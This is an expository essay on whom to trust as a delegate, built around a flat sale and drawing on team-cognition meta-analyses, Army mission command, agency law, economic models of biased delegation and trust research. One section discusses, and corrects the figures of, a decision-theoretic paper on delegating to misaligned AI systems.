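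### Evidence from teams

If shared context helps people act for one another, groups that have more of it should do better. Organisational psychologists have tested this by studying "shared mental models", the knowledge that lets team members form similar, accurate expectations of the task and of each other. The idea came from watching expert teams coordinate while barely speaking. Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2023) report in *Conditioning team cognition* that researchers have done hundreds of studies of team cognition, in places such as boardrooms, cockpits, nuclear power plants and locker rooms.

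In 2010, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus published two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The larger, *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, combined 65 studies of team cognition and found a correlation of .38 with team performance, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was .32 for knowledge that members held in common and .44 for "transactive memory", in which members know different things and know who knows what. The smaller, *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, combined 23 studies and found that shared mental models correlated .33 with performance and .22 with team process, meaning how members worked together.

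These relationships are moderate. A correlation of .33 accounts for about 11% of the variation in performance between teams, even after a correction for imperfect measurement that raises the figures. The correlations don't show that shared knowledge causes success, because teams that work well together may come to think alike as a result.

The larger meta-analysis, by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, checked whether team cognition adds anything to two other likely causes of success, team cohesion and the way members work together. Those two explained 11.6% of the variation in performance, and adding team cognition raised the figure to 18.4%. So a team's knowledge seems to matter beyond how attached its members are and how well they coordinate. But the calculation left out members' individual skill, so we can't tell from it whether context matters separately from competence.

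The correlation with team process depended on how researchers measured shared models. It was −.05 when they used questionnaires or rating scales, and .27 when they asked members how closely different parts of the task were related, which captured how people organised their knowledge. (Shared models predicted performance with either method.) This suggests that a briefing could fail even when an owner and her agent agree that the price and the tenant both matter, because they might still disagree about which matters more.

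The result for transactive memory is encouraging for an owner who can't explain everything, because an agent who doesn't know her views on tenants can ring her, as long as the agent knows she is the person to ask. But whether this kind of knowledge matters more than shared knowledge is unsettled. When Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) added newer studies, the earlier findings mostly held, but shared knowledge was now more strongly related to performance than transactive memory was.

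Most of this research is about groups of colleagues, not an owner and her agent. The closest comparison may be teams whose members exchange some information but do much of the work alone. In the larger meta-analysis, shared knowledge correlated .38 with performance in these moderately interdependent teams and .28 in highly interdependent ones, so shared knowledge doesn't seem to be less useful when people work apart.

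### Mission command

Armies have long had to delegate to people they can't supervise. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) describes an approach in which commanders set the goal and let subordinates decide how to achieve it. The approach has seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. According to Small Wars Journal's *Empowering a Mission Command Climate*, the Army listed six principles until it added competence in the 2019 revision.

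The approach goes back to Prussian reformers who rebuilt their army after Napoleon defeated it at Jena. They realised that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Context therefore has to travel in both directions, because the general knows the purpose of the campaign and the subordinate can see that the enemy has moved. Similarly, the owner's agent learns things at viewings that the owner can't know from abroad, for example that every buyer has noticed the damp.

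Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation that should exist when it ends. It should allow subordinates to act without further orders when the plan stops working. The Army wants soldiers two levels down to be able to remember it, and advises commanders to deliver it in person where possible so that subordinates can clear up doubts immediately. The owner could have given her sister enough guidance by writing, "I want a fair price by autumn, and I want the tenant to be able to stay."

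A statement of intent can't make a delegate care about what the owner wants. The Army addresses that problem under the principle of mutual trust, which it bases on competence, character and commitment. Competence is also a principle in its own right, so the seven principles of mission command overlap. But shared understanding is still a separate requirement, because a subordinate can be competent and trusted without knowing the situation.

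The U.S. Army calls shared understanding "perishable" and warns commanders not to assume they have it. Common training gives even hastily assembled units some shared understanding, but commanders have to build the rest through discussion and maintain it as the situation changes.

In April 1864, during the American Civil War, General Grant asked General Sherman to break up Johnston's army and damage the enemy's resources. Grant left the plan of campaign to Sherman, but asked him to submit it as early as he could. Sherman replied with a plan and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Banks, another Union general. In Clark and Brennan's terms, this was strong evidence of understanding, because Sherman could hardly have added that point without grasping how his part fitted into the whole. The owner could ask her sister for similar evidence, such as an explanation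 of how she would choose between two offers.

A manual that includes well-chosen historical successes is evidence of what an army believes, but it doesn't prove that mission command works. Mission command has also fallen short in practice. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend admits that many soldiers find the idea "confusing or insincere". Some of them see a large gap between what it should be and what happens.

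### What the law lets an agent assume

Lawyers also separate what a delegate knows from how skilled or loyal they are. In law, an agent is anyone who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control, so the owner's sister would be an agent even if she had never sold a flat. The main American summary of agency law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often rely on it, although it is not a statute.

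Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent owes the principal duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care, in section 8.08, requires the care, competence and diligence that agents in similar circumstances normally show. The duty of loyalty requires the agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. The agent may not take a payment from a buyer or use the owner's confidential information for anyone else's purposes. An agent who wanted to buy the flat would have to tell the owner every fact that could reasonably affect her judgement and then get her consent.

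The agent's authority, rather than either duty, determines what the agent may do. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces with examples, defines that authority. It covers what the principal has expressed or implied, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. Someone hired to fix a car's brakes can choose which socket to use, but can't open a research laboratory to develop better brakes.

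The Restatement also explains when an agent's understanding is reasonable. If the agent knows what the principal means by certain words, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would interpret the words in context, including the circumstances the agent has notice of and the agent's duty of loyalty.

Under this rule, two agents can receive the same instruction and have different authority. Suppose the owner tells her neighbour and her sister to find "a decent buyer". The neighbour knows she means someone who will keep the tenant, so he would exceed his authority by selling to anyone else. The sister doesn't know this and might reasonably think "decent" means honest and able to pay. She could then sell to the buyer who evicts the tenant without exceeding her authority or breaching either duty. The owner, who was best placed to prevent this,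 would have to accept the result.

But ignorance doesn't excuse every interpretation. In one of Open Casebook's examples, Paul hires Adam to sign contracts for first-edition gaming books. The seller turns out to be Paul's enemy from school, and slips in a clause that would send Paul's claims for the bullying to private arbitration instead of a court. Adam has no authority to agree to that, because no reasonable person would think Paul's wish to buy books covered it. In a similar real case from 2018, a tax and estate planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement that came with a client's hospital admission form, and the court held that the lawyer had no authority to do so.

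Under section 3.09, an agent's authority also ends when circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If the neighbour hears that the owner has lost her job abroad and is coming home to live in the flat, he should probably stop looking for buyers, even though she hasn't told him to.

### Is context just part of competence?

Philosophers who treat such knowledge as part of competence could object to listing context separately. If the sister agreed to find a buyer the owner would accept but didn't know whom the owner would accept, she wasn't able to do what she had agreed to do. Knowing what to ask is also a skill, and a good estate agent asks every client about sitting tenants.

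When an estate agent finishes selling one owner's flat and starts work for another client, the agent keeps the ability to price a flat or to tell when a buyer is bluffing. But what the agent learned about the first owner's wishes is of no use to the new client. Context, unlike skill, therefore belongs to the relationship between a particular delegate and a particular principal.

Context and competence also differ in how people can pass them on. If the owner changes agents, she can tell the new one about the tenant in a ten-minute phone call, but she can't pass on the old agent's skill at negotiation. If she calls both kinds of failure incompetence, she may dismiss an excellent agent when she only needed to ring them, or send longer and longer briefings to someone who will never be able to sell a flat.

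Skill and context are not always easy to separate. An agent may know one street so well that their skill is much less useful elsewhere. Some context is also hard to put into a briefing. After thirty years, the sister can probably tell when the owner minds something despite saying she doesn't. The owner can't brief anyone on an assumption she doesn't know she is making, although a skilled agent may draw it out of her. The agent can still use that skill with every client, but has to get new answers from each one.

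### Knowing someone well

Shared context can also look like evidence of loyalty, because the two often grow together. The U.S. Army bases trust largely on shared experience, and holds that shared understanding both supports trust and comes from it. Over thirty years, the sister has learned a lot about what the owner wants, which helps her do the job well. Those years also gave the owner evidence of her sister's loyalty, and so a reason to give her the job.

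A delegate can know what the owner wants without her having good reason to trust them to act on it. Her ex-husband may know better than anyone which buyers she would refuse, but their shared history may be excellent evidence that he would choose one of them. An agent she has just briefed by phone may know as much about the tenant as the neighbour does, but the owner has gained almost no evidence that the agent will act on that knowledge. Similarly, an AI assistant with access to ten years of her email may have far more context than her sister, but that access doesn't show what it will do with the information.

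Even a long shared history may contain little evidence of motives. The Army observes that soldiers need to see values in action before those values can be a basis for trust. After years of pleasant dinners with the neighbour, the owner still knows little about what he would do if a buyer offered him £5,000 to forget the tenant. She would learn more from the time he found her wallet and returned it with the cash still inside.

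## When is a more able delegate with different goals the better choice?

The owner may not find anyone who is skilled, loyal and familiar with her situation, so she may have to choose between an excellent agent who wants a quick sale and a mediocre one who shares her goals. Economists can use a simple model of delegation to calculate how much disagreement a principal should accept in return for a delegate's knowledge.

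### How much bias is too much?

Suppose the right asking price is somewhere between £300,000 and £400,000, and the owner has been away for so long that every price in this range seems equally likely to her. The model rescales the range so that £300,000 is 0 and £400,000 is 1. Her loss is the square of the difference between her asking price and the right price, so a £20,000 mistake is four times as bad as a £10,000 one.

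If she sets the price herself, her best choice is the middle of the range, £350,000. Her average loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083.

The agent knows the right price exactly, but wants a faster sale and would always ask for less. Economists call the difference the agent's bias, b. If the agent sets the price, the owner loses b² every time, so she gains by delegating when b² is less than the 1/12 she loses by guessing, or when b is below about 0.29. She should delegate to an agent who underprices by £20,000 (a loss of 0.04), but not to one who underprices by £30,000 (a loss of 0.09). Small differences in goals matter very little in this model. If the agent underprices by £5,000, the owner loses 0.0025, about 3% of her loss from guessing.

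She could also ask the agent for the right price and then set it herself. But an agent with a bias of 0.2 will choose its answer according to how she will use it. If she took the answer at face value, the agent would name a figure £20,000 too low. If she added £20,000 to correct for this, the agent would go lower still. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that only vague advice is credible in such a situation. Here the agent can credibly tell her only whether the right price is above or below £390,000. She will then ask for £395,000 or £345,000, the middle of the range that remains. If the right price is exactly £390,000, the agent would like to ask for £370,000. That is £25,000 away from both of her possible prices, so the agent has no reason to lie. Her average loss is about 0.061, which is better than guessing but worse than the 0.04 she would lose by letting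 the agent decide.

So an owner who keeps the decision loses most of the agent's knowledge. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) found more generally that a principal does better by delegating to a better-informed agent than by asking for advice, as long as the conflict between their goals isn't too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the flat example, delegating beats asking for advice at every bias below 0.29.

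Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. One likely reason is that an agent who expects a veto will propose whatever can get past it, so the proposals reflect less of what the agent knows. A limit set in advance can work better. If the owner forbids the agent with a bias of 0.2 to ask for less than £320,000, her average loss falls from 0.04 to about 0.029. She will ask slightly too much when the right price is very low, but she avoids some of the worst underpricing. To set the limit, she needs to know which way the agent is biased, but not the right price.

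### Estate agents selling their own homes

Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared homes that real estate agents sold for clients with homes that agents owned themselves. After allowing for observable differences, the agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. We would expect this if agents persuade their clients to sell too cheaply and too quickly.

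On a £350,000 flat, 3.7% is about £13,000. If the whole difference came from agents underpricing their clients' homes, the bias in the flat example would be 0.13. The owner would then lose about 0.017 by delegating, a fifth of what she would lose by guessing.

But the answer depends on how much she knows about the right price. If she could narrow it to a £30,000 range, say by looking up what the flats next door sold for, and chose the middle, her typical error would be about £8,700. She would do better to set the price herself than to let the agent take £13,000 off. With these figures, delegating is the better choice only if her range is wider than about £45,000.

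The bias may also be much smaller, since the premium disappeared in the study by Liu, Nowak and colleagues. This strengthens the case for hiring an agent as far as price is concerned. Neither study measured what agents do about a client's tenant.

### Adding skill and context

In the standard model, the delegate has perfect knowledge, which no estate agent has. The extension below drops that assumption. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

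Suppose a delegate also makes random errors of two kinds. Some come from limited skill, and some from not knowing the owner's circumstances, such as how much money she would give up to keep her tenant. If both kinds average out to zero and are independent of each other, then:

average loss = bias² + variance of the skill error + variance of the context error

The table applies this to the agent, who is very skilled and has a bias of 0.1, and to the neighbour, who is less skilled but knows the owner and has a bias of 0.05.

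| Delegate | Bias² | Skill | Context | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, before a briefing | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.065 |
| Neighbour | 0.0025 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.0375 |
| Agent, after a briefing | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.025 |

The neighbour is the better choice until the owner briefs the agent. A phone call that more than halves the agent's context error is enough to make the agent the better choice, even though the agent still has different goals from hers. Removing the agent's bias completely would have reduced the agent's loss only to 0.055, and perfect skill would have reduced it only to 0.06, neither of which is low enough to beat the neighbour.

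So the owner should find out which of the three terms is largest before she tries to improve a delegate or looks for a new one.

This illustration's weak point is its assumption that the terms are independent. A briefing may give a biased agent something to use against the owner, such as her deadline. If that raised the agent's bias from 0.1 to 0.15, the total after the briefing would be 0.0375, the same as the neighbour's.

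### Asking a loyal adviser and an expert

The owner could also consult both the agent and the neighbour and then decide for herself. But Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) show in *The Choice of Political Advisors* that two opinions can be worse than one.

In their model, a leader must choose a number as close as possible to an unknown one between 0 and 1, with the same squared loss as before. She has one piece of yes-or-no evidence. An expert has a separate, equally good piece of evidence, but he is biased. A more loyal adviser has a smaller bias and weaker evidence. Nobody can check what the advisers report.

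An adviser who wants a higher number than the leader does will lie if the lie would raise her choice by less than twice his bias, which is the gap between the numbers they want. Suppose his bias is 0.11. If he tells the truth, her choice is 0.11 below what he wants. A lie that raises her choice by 0.25 overshoots what he wants by 0.14, which leaves him worse off than the truth. A lie that raises it by 0.2 overshoots by only 0.09, so he gains.

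The more other evidence she has, the less a lie moves her estimate. With only her own evidence and the expert's, a false report moves it by 1/4, so the expert will be honest if his bias is no more than 1/8. If she also listens to a loyal adviser whose evidence is almost as good, the same lie moves her estimate by only about 1/5, and the expert will be honest only if his bias is no more than about 1/10. An expert with a bias of 0.11 would therefore start lying if she consulted the loyal adviser as well.

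If advice is easy to get and the loyal adviser's own bias is small, the leader's best choice therefore depends on the expert's bias. When it is small, she should consult both advisers. When it is larger, she should consult only the expert, because dropping the loyal adviser keeps the expert honest. When it is larger still, the expert will lie either way, so she should consult only the loyal adviser.

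Migrow and colleagues find the same reversals when the advisers' evidence can take any value in a range, rather than just yes or no. In their numerical example, the leader consults both advisers up to a bias of about 0.113, only the expert in the very narrow range from there to about 0.12, and the loyal adviser above that.

They also consider a leader who doesn't know how biased the expert is. If she becomes more confident that he is as loyal as the other adviser, she may want to consult both, although a biased expert would then lie to her. She accepts that risk because she gets the loyal adviser's evidence either way. So evidence that an expert is loyal can be a reason to hire a second adviser.

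Migrow and colleagues give the example of President Obama, who kept Robert Gates, his predecessor's defence secretary, despite their differences over the Iraq War. They chose such cases to fit the model, so the cases don't test it. They also suspect that advisers who care about their reputation behave differently, because a leader with two advisers can compare their reports. An agent who hopes for recommendations might well quote a price more carefully if the neighbour will quote one too.

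The leader in this model shouldn't hand her decision over to the expert, although the owner in the flat example should. If the leader told the expert what she knew and let him decide, she would lose 1/24 plus the square of his bias. If his bias is at most 1/8, she can get his honest advice and lose only 1/24. If it is larger, she does better to rely on her own evidence and lose 1/18. Delegating to someone biased is worthwhile only if he knows much more than the principal. The estate agent knew the right price and the owner had no idea, but the expert's evidence is no better than the leader's.

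### When skill makes a delegate worse

In all these calculations, a more skilled delegate is at least as good as a less skilled one with the same bias, because the delegate's preferred price rises and falls with the right price, staying a fixed distance below it. The reverse is true for delegates who want the opposite of what the principal wants.

Suppose the owner has two potential buyers. Choosing the one who will keep the tenant is worth +1 to her, and choosing the one who will evict him is worth −1. A delegate correctly identifies which is which with probability q. If the delegate wants the tenant to stay, the owner's expected payoff is q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1. If the delegate wants him gone, it is 1 − 2q.

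At q = 0.5 both delegates are guessing, so she can expect 0 from either. At q = 0.9 she can expect 0.8 from the loyal delegate and −0.8 from the hostile one, her ex-husband, who would do her less harm if he knew her less well.

More often the owner isn't sure which kind of delegate she has. If s is the probability that the delegate shares her goal, her expected gain is (2s − 1)(2q − 1). Skill and shared goals are multiplied here, not added as they were in the table. If s is 0.9, raising q from 0.7 to 0.9 doubles her expected gain, from 0.32 to 0.64. If s is 0.4, the same improvement in skill doubles her expected loss, from 0.08 to 0.16. So before she looks for a more able delegate, she needs to know whether the delegate is more likely than not to share her goal on this question.

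The same agent can be biased on one question and opposed to the owner on another. Both want more money for the flat and differ only about how long to wait for it. But an agent who finds an empty flat easier to sell wants the tenant out, and the owner doesn't. She would be sensible to leave the price to the agent and choose the buyer herself.

### Trusting someone with every decision

Splitting up the decisions takes effort, so an owner abroad may prefer to sign a power of attorney and let someone else handle everything. In *Deference Done Better* (2021), Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues ask what a person would have to think of an expert to want to hand over every decision. They assume that the expert uses the principal's own payoffs, so the two differ in their beliefs but not in their goals.

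Even a completely loyal expert can do worse than the principal would alone. In one example, the principal thinks each of two possibilities is 50% likely, while the expert always gives an 80% probability to the false one. The principal has to bet on one of them, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. Her expected gain is 0 if she chooses for herself, but she always loses 1 if the expert chooses, just as she would with a hostile delegate who had perfect knowledge.

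Dorst and colleagues propose a condition called total trust. A principal totally trusts an expert if, for any quantity, learning that the expert's estimate is at least some number t would make her own estimate at least t as well. For example, if she learned that her agent expected the flat to fetch at least £340,000, she would expect at least £340,000 too. They prove that a principal totally trusts an expert if and only if she would never expect to do better by making a decision herself.

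Someone can have total trust in an expert without copying the expert's opinions. Suppose the owner thinks it 50% likely that a buyer will pull out. If the buyer is going to pull out, her solicitor will be 90% confident of it, and if he isn't, the solicitor will be 80% confident that he won't. When the owner hears "90%", she can be certain that the buyer will pull out, which makes her more confident than the solicitor. She should still let the solicitor decide what to do, because the solicitor's opinion is closer to the truth than her original 50% in both cases.

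Delegating can make sense even when the expert is overconfident. *Local Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a person who is wrong more than 25% of the time when she is 75% confident. If you have to decide whether to delegate before you learn how confident she is, you may still do at least as well by letting her choose as by choosing yourself, whatever is at stake.

Yet total trust requires more than believing the expert about matters of fact, because a decision depends on how large the gains and losses are as well as on how likely they are. Dorst and colleagues found a case in which a principal would defer to an expert on every yes-or-no question and still expect to lose by handing over a decision. She considers three possible outcomes 17%, 56% and 27% likely, and is offered an option that pays 29, −3 or −13 respectively. The expert would take the option in every case, but by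 the principal's own probabilities it loses 0.26 on average, so she should refuse it. Similarly, an owner may believe everything her agent says about whether buyers are honest, or whether the market will fall, and still have reason not to let the agent accept offers.

Few people deserve total trust on every subject. Dorst and colleagues point out that you might defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. They therefore also describe a local version of total trust, in which the principal hands over only the decisions whose results depend on a particular question.

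### When the delegate's goals differ too

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) also accounts for differences in goals. It focuses on AI systems, but its results apply to any delegate who chooses consistently according to some set of beliefs and goals.

They show that handing over every possible decision requires almost complete agreement. If the owner learned exactly what her delegate believes and wants, and took account of it in her own opinions, the delegate would have to share any preference she then had between two options.

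The proof relies on a single disagreement. Suppose the owner would still prefer a buyer who offers £320,000 and will keep the tenant, while the delegate would prefer one who offers £330,000 and will evict him. The owner might have to choose between just these two buyers, and she would rather make that choice herself, so she doesn't want to hand over every decision. The proof also uses a decision in which both options have the same result if the delegate turns out to have other beliefs or goals, so nothing can make up for the delegate's mistake.

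A delegate can fail this strict test over a difference the owner would hardly care about, such as which font to use in the advert, even if they agree on everything else. The result shows that an owner who gives a delegate unlimited authority can't rely on the delegate's skill to make up for every difference in what they want. It doesn't show that an imperfectly aligned delegate is dangerous, or even a bad choice on average.

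Handing over one kind of decision requires much less. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, the principal thinks rain is 50% likely and must accept or refuse a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't know yet. Her delegate will be either 60% or 40% confident of rain. She believes the delegate is far too cautious, and that it will certainly rain if the delegate is 60% confident and certainly stay dry if the delegate is 40% confident. If the price is between 0.4 and 0.6, the delegate will buy the bet only when it is going to rain, so she gains by delegating. At any other price the delegate will make the same choice she would have, so she loses nothing.

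She and the delegate still disagree about some bets. If the price were 0.9 and she knew the delegate was 60% confident, she would want to buy and the delegate would refuse. But she can never use that knowledge, because she has to choose whether to delegate before she learns how confident the delegate is.

The principal and delegate in this example have the same goals and differ only in their beliefs. A similar case arises when their goals differ. If the owner first lists the buyers who will keep the tenant, she can let the agent choose among them on price, and it won't matter that the agent doesn't care about the tenant. This works only if she has checked the buyers properly, since instructions leave gaps.

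### Two boxes

Herrmann and colleagues also work through examples in which a principal, Alice, must either decide for herself whether to open a box or let Bob, a misaligned but better-informed delegate, decide for her. Their figures contain mistakes, one of which reverses a conclusion.

In one example, the box contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Alice would open it and gain 2 on average. Before choosing, Bob learns one of the two amounts not in the box. But his payoff is either 4 higher than hers or 3 lower, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens a box she would want shut or leaves shut a box she would want open.

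By the paper's own table, Bob's choices would bring Alice 23/12, or about 1.92. She should therefore decide for herself, as the paper concludes, but her advantage is small. The paper gives Bob a much worse score than it should. Each person's score is the size of their mistakes minus the size of their correct choices (their gains), so lower is better. Alice scores −24/12. The paper puts Bob's gains at 32/12 and his score at −11/12, but its table gives him gains of 43/12 and a score of −22/12.

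With the corrected figures, we can also separate the effect of Bob's knowledge from the effect of his goals. A delegate with Bob's information and Alice's goals would bring her 28/12, which is 4/12 more than she gets by choosing for herself. The difference between Bob's goals and hers reduces that 28/12 by 5/12.

In the other example, the box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225. The average is −$12.50, so Alice would leave it shut and get nothing. Bob charges $50 and again learns one amount that is not in the box. He judges each amount by its square root, so a loss of $400 feels to him like −20 and a gain of $225 like 15. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should delegate despite the fee, and that Bob's dislike of risk protects her from the large loss.

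But Bob's choices are worth only about $22.92 to her before the fee. If she pays him $50 whatever he does, she loses $27.08 on average. If she pays him only when he opens the box, which he does half the time, she still loses $2.08. In either case, she should keep the box shut. The paper's main text gives Bob's score without subtracting the fee.

Bob's attitude to risk doesn't protect Alice either. Taking square roots shrinks the $400 loss far more than the gains, so Bob opens the box in one situation where Alice, with the same information, would leave it shut. A delegate with Bob's information and Alice's goals would be worth about $29.17 to her.

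The corrected example still supports a weaker version of the paper's claim. If Bob charged $20, Alice would gain by hiring him even though he wants something different from her. But Bob's greater knowledge makes him a good choice only if the value of his choices to Alice, minus his fee, is more than she would get on her own.

### What the delegate can reach

A delegate may also have options that the principal lacks. Herrmann and colleagues call this the delegate's reach and treat it separately from accuracy and goals. An estate agent with a list of cash buyers who never look at adverts has more reach than the owner, even if the agent is no better at choosing between two offers.

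In one example, Alice and Bob have the same goals and information. Alice will face one of three boxes at random. One is worth 2 on average and the others are worth nothing to her, so she can expect about 0.67. Bob will face one of five boxes at random, those three and two better ones worth 2.5 and 5, so he can expect 1.9. Alice gains by letting Bob act for her, and would still gain if he kept up to 1.23 of that value for himself.

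Herrmann and colleagues note that a principal gains even from a delegate who tries to do as badly as possible for her, if the delegate's worst option is better for her than her own best one. If every buyer the ex-husband could find would keep the tenant and pay more than anyone the owner could find herself, she would do better by letting him choose, even if he picked the buyer she liked least.

Reach can also do harm, because it may give a delegate options worse than any the principal could have chosen. If the owner lets the agent show buyers round, the worst likely outcome is a wasted month. If she also lets the agent sign a contract, the agent can sell to a buyer she would have refused, and she may not be able to undo the sale. The agent's skill and goals are the same in both cases, but the owner needs much better evidence about those goals before letting the agent sign.

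## Do people in fact put ability or shared values first?

The calculations above show which delegate the owner ought to choose, but most people choose on an impression, and psychologists disagree about what goes into it. Those who study workplaces tend to find that ability matters most, while those who study how the public judges hazards such as nuclear waste tend to find that shared values do. Experiments in which people pick an adviser help explain the disagreement, because participants often mistake agreement with themselves for ability.

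### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Much of the research on trust at work starts from a model that Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published in 1995. They divide trustworthiness into ability (competence), benevolence and integrity. Benevolent delegates want to help the principal regardless of what they earn by it. Delegates with integrity follow principles that the principal accepts. An agent who dislikes the owner but would never hide an offer from her has integrity without benevolence.

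Benevolence is close to Baier's goodwill, and integrity partly resembles Hawley's commitments. The model doesn't treat shared context as a separate factor. If the owner filled in a questionnaire about her sister after the wrong buyer had evicted the tenant, she would probably have to record her sister's ignorance as a lack of ability.

In 2007, Jason Colquitt, Brent Scott and Jeffery LePine combined 132 independent samples in a meta-analysis. They found that ability, benevolence and integrity each contribute to trust separately, and that ability contributes most.

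Ability may come out clearly ahead here partly because people in such studies are mostly judging someone in their own organisation. Employers try not to hire dishonest people, and they have rules that limit what a selfish colleague can do. If nearly everyone you work with is honest enough, differences in honesty can't explain much of why you trust some of them more than others.

Investment games can leave players with no protection against a greedy partner. In one version, a player decides how much money to pass to a partner, who then has to solve a puzzle. If the partner solves it, the money is multiplied by eight, and the partner either splits it or keeps it all. If the partner fails, the money is lost. Players who have seen the partner's record pass more to a good puzzle-solver than to a bad one if the partner has shared before, but skill makes almost no difference if the partner has kept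 everything. When the rules force even a greedy partner to hand back a quarter, players pass more to a skilled partner whether or not that partner has shared before.

The payoffs explain part of how players choose. For each euro they pass on, a skilled and generous partner returns four, while a skilled and greedy one returns nothing. A generous partner who fails the puzzle also returns nothing, because skill and good intentions multiply here, as they did for the owner who wasn't sure whether her delegate shared her goal. Yet players still pass more to that partner than to a greedy one who succeeds, perhaps because they think even a skilled person can fail a puzzle.

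An employment contract may protect a manager as the compulsory quarter protects a player, by limiting the damage that bad intentions can do. That would leave ability as the main thing to judge. The owner who hires an agent from abroad has less protection than a manager, so she has more reason to care about the agent's character than the workplace figures suggest.

The balance also depends on who is judging. In *Formation of Stakeholder Trust in Business and the Role of Personal Values*, Pirson, Martin and Parmar (2017) showed people descriptions of invented companies, graded from A+ to F on qualities such as competence, honesty and care for stakeholders, and asked how far they agreed with the statement "I trust this company". Competence and character affected trust differently depending on the respondent's role towards the company and personal values. However, the study measured opinions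 about firms, and respondents had nothing at stake.

### Sharing the values at stake

Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich studied trust in the people who manage hazards. They proposed that someone who lives near a nuclear waste site, and usually can't tell whether the engineers are any good, asks whether the people in charge seem to share the values that matter in the case. Psychologists call this salient value similarity. Differences over other values shouldn't count. The owner needn't share her agent's religion, but she would want the agent to agree that a tenant's home can matter more than a few thousand pounds.

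Earle and Cvetkovich measured this similarity with six seven-point scales, such as "same goals as me" to "different goals" and "acts as I would" to "acts against me". In two studies of a nuclear waste agency, the answers correlated .66 and .68 with how much people said they trusted the agency. These are strong correlations, nearly twice as large as those between team cognition and performance. Researchers have since asked people similar questions about artificial agents.

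*Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception* (2000) applied the theory to University of Zürich students' answers to questions about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. It proposed that people trust those who hold similar values, and that this trust makes a technology seem more beneficial and less risky. The students' answers fitted this model very well. People who see large benefits in a technology usually see small risks in it, and this link weakened when the analysis held trust constant, as one would expect if trust affected both perceptions.

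Critics of this research hold that prior attitudes could produce the same pattern. A student who already approves of nuclear power may for that reason see little danger in it, large benefits, and sensible operators who think as he does. His trust would then reflect his approval rather than cause it. A single survey can't show which explanation is right, because the answers would be correlated under either one. The scales are also worded so similarly that someone who reports that an agency "acts as I would" and then reports trusting it may have given nearly the same answer twice.

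### Trust in motives, confidence in competence

Earle later worked with Michael Siegrist and Heinz Gutscher on the trust, confidence and cooperation model, which also accounts for ability. In this model, similar values lead people to trust a source's motives, and a good record gives them confidence in its competence. Both make people more willing to cooperate, for instance by taking the source's advice.

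The model also allows perceived motives to affect how people interpret past performance. If you think an adviser means well, you may judge a bad forecast less harshly. Siegrist and his colleagues included this effect because research on first impressions suggests that information about a person's morality tends to outweigh information about their performance.

Surveys have broadly supported the model, with some exceptions. When Siegrist and his colleagues asked people about the risks of electromagnetic fields, they found that a source's past performance was only weakly linked to confidence in it, while trust in its motives affected confidence directly. They suspected that respondents knew too little about these fields to judge a source's record, so they relied on its motives instead. Earle and Siegrist then compared a familiar risk with an unfamiliar one. The link between record and confidence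 was stronger for the familiar risk, but the results for the unfamiliar one didn't quite match the earlier survey.

To avoid the critics' objection, researchers need to choose the adviser's values themselves. Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, did this with 152 students at University College London. The students estimated the yearly risk of death from 32 activities, including scuba diving, rail travel and taking heroin. For each, they saw advice from a government agency and from a consumer organisation. One adviser's figures typically missed the true risk by about 5%, and the other's by about 20%. The students were shown the true risk after each of the first 16 estimates, but not after the last 16.

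Beforehand, each student had agreed or disagreed with five statements, such as "money matters more than most things". Text beside each adviser's photograph showed that the adviser had given either the same five answers as the student or the opposite ones. Students put more trust in the more accurate adviser, but also in the like-minded one, even though these answers had no bearing on counting deaths. The two effects were separate, and there was no sign that students overlooked a like-minded adviser's mistakes. Students also put somewhat more trust in advisers of their own sex and age group.

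Twyman and colleagues measured the students' trust both by their ratings and by how close their estimates were to each adviser's. On the scale used, 0.5 means equal trust in the two advisers and 1 means trusting only the better one. Trust averaged 0.57 by the ratings when the agency was the better adviser and 0.55 when the consumer organisation was. By the closeness of estimates, it averaged 0.61 and 0.58 respectively. The students therefore favoured the better adviser somewhat more in their estimates than in their ratings. People may rely on the better adviser by intuition, without fully noticing, or ratings from memory may be a cruder measure.

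But neither figure is high. If two advisers' errors are independent and you know their typical size, you should weight each adviser by 1 divided by the square of that size. That gives 400 for the better adviser and 25 for the worse one, so the better adviser should get about 94% of the weight. The students gave the better adviser roughly 60%. They had only 16 examples to learn from, which partly excuses this, but they noticed the difference in skill without realising how much it mattered.

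The students also filled in Earle and Cvetkovich's scales. Similarity correlated only .25 and .30 with stated trust, far below the figures for the nuclear waste agency. Twyman and colleagues suggest this may be because their students judged many different hazards. The lower correlations would also be expected if prior attitudes had inflated the earlier figures. The experiment therefore supports the view that similar values cause some trust, but less than the surveys imply.

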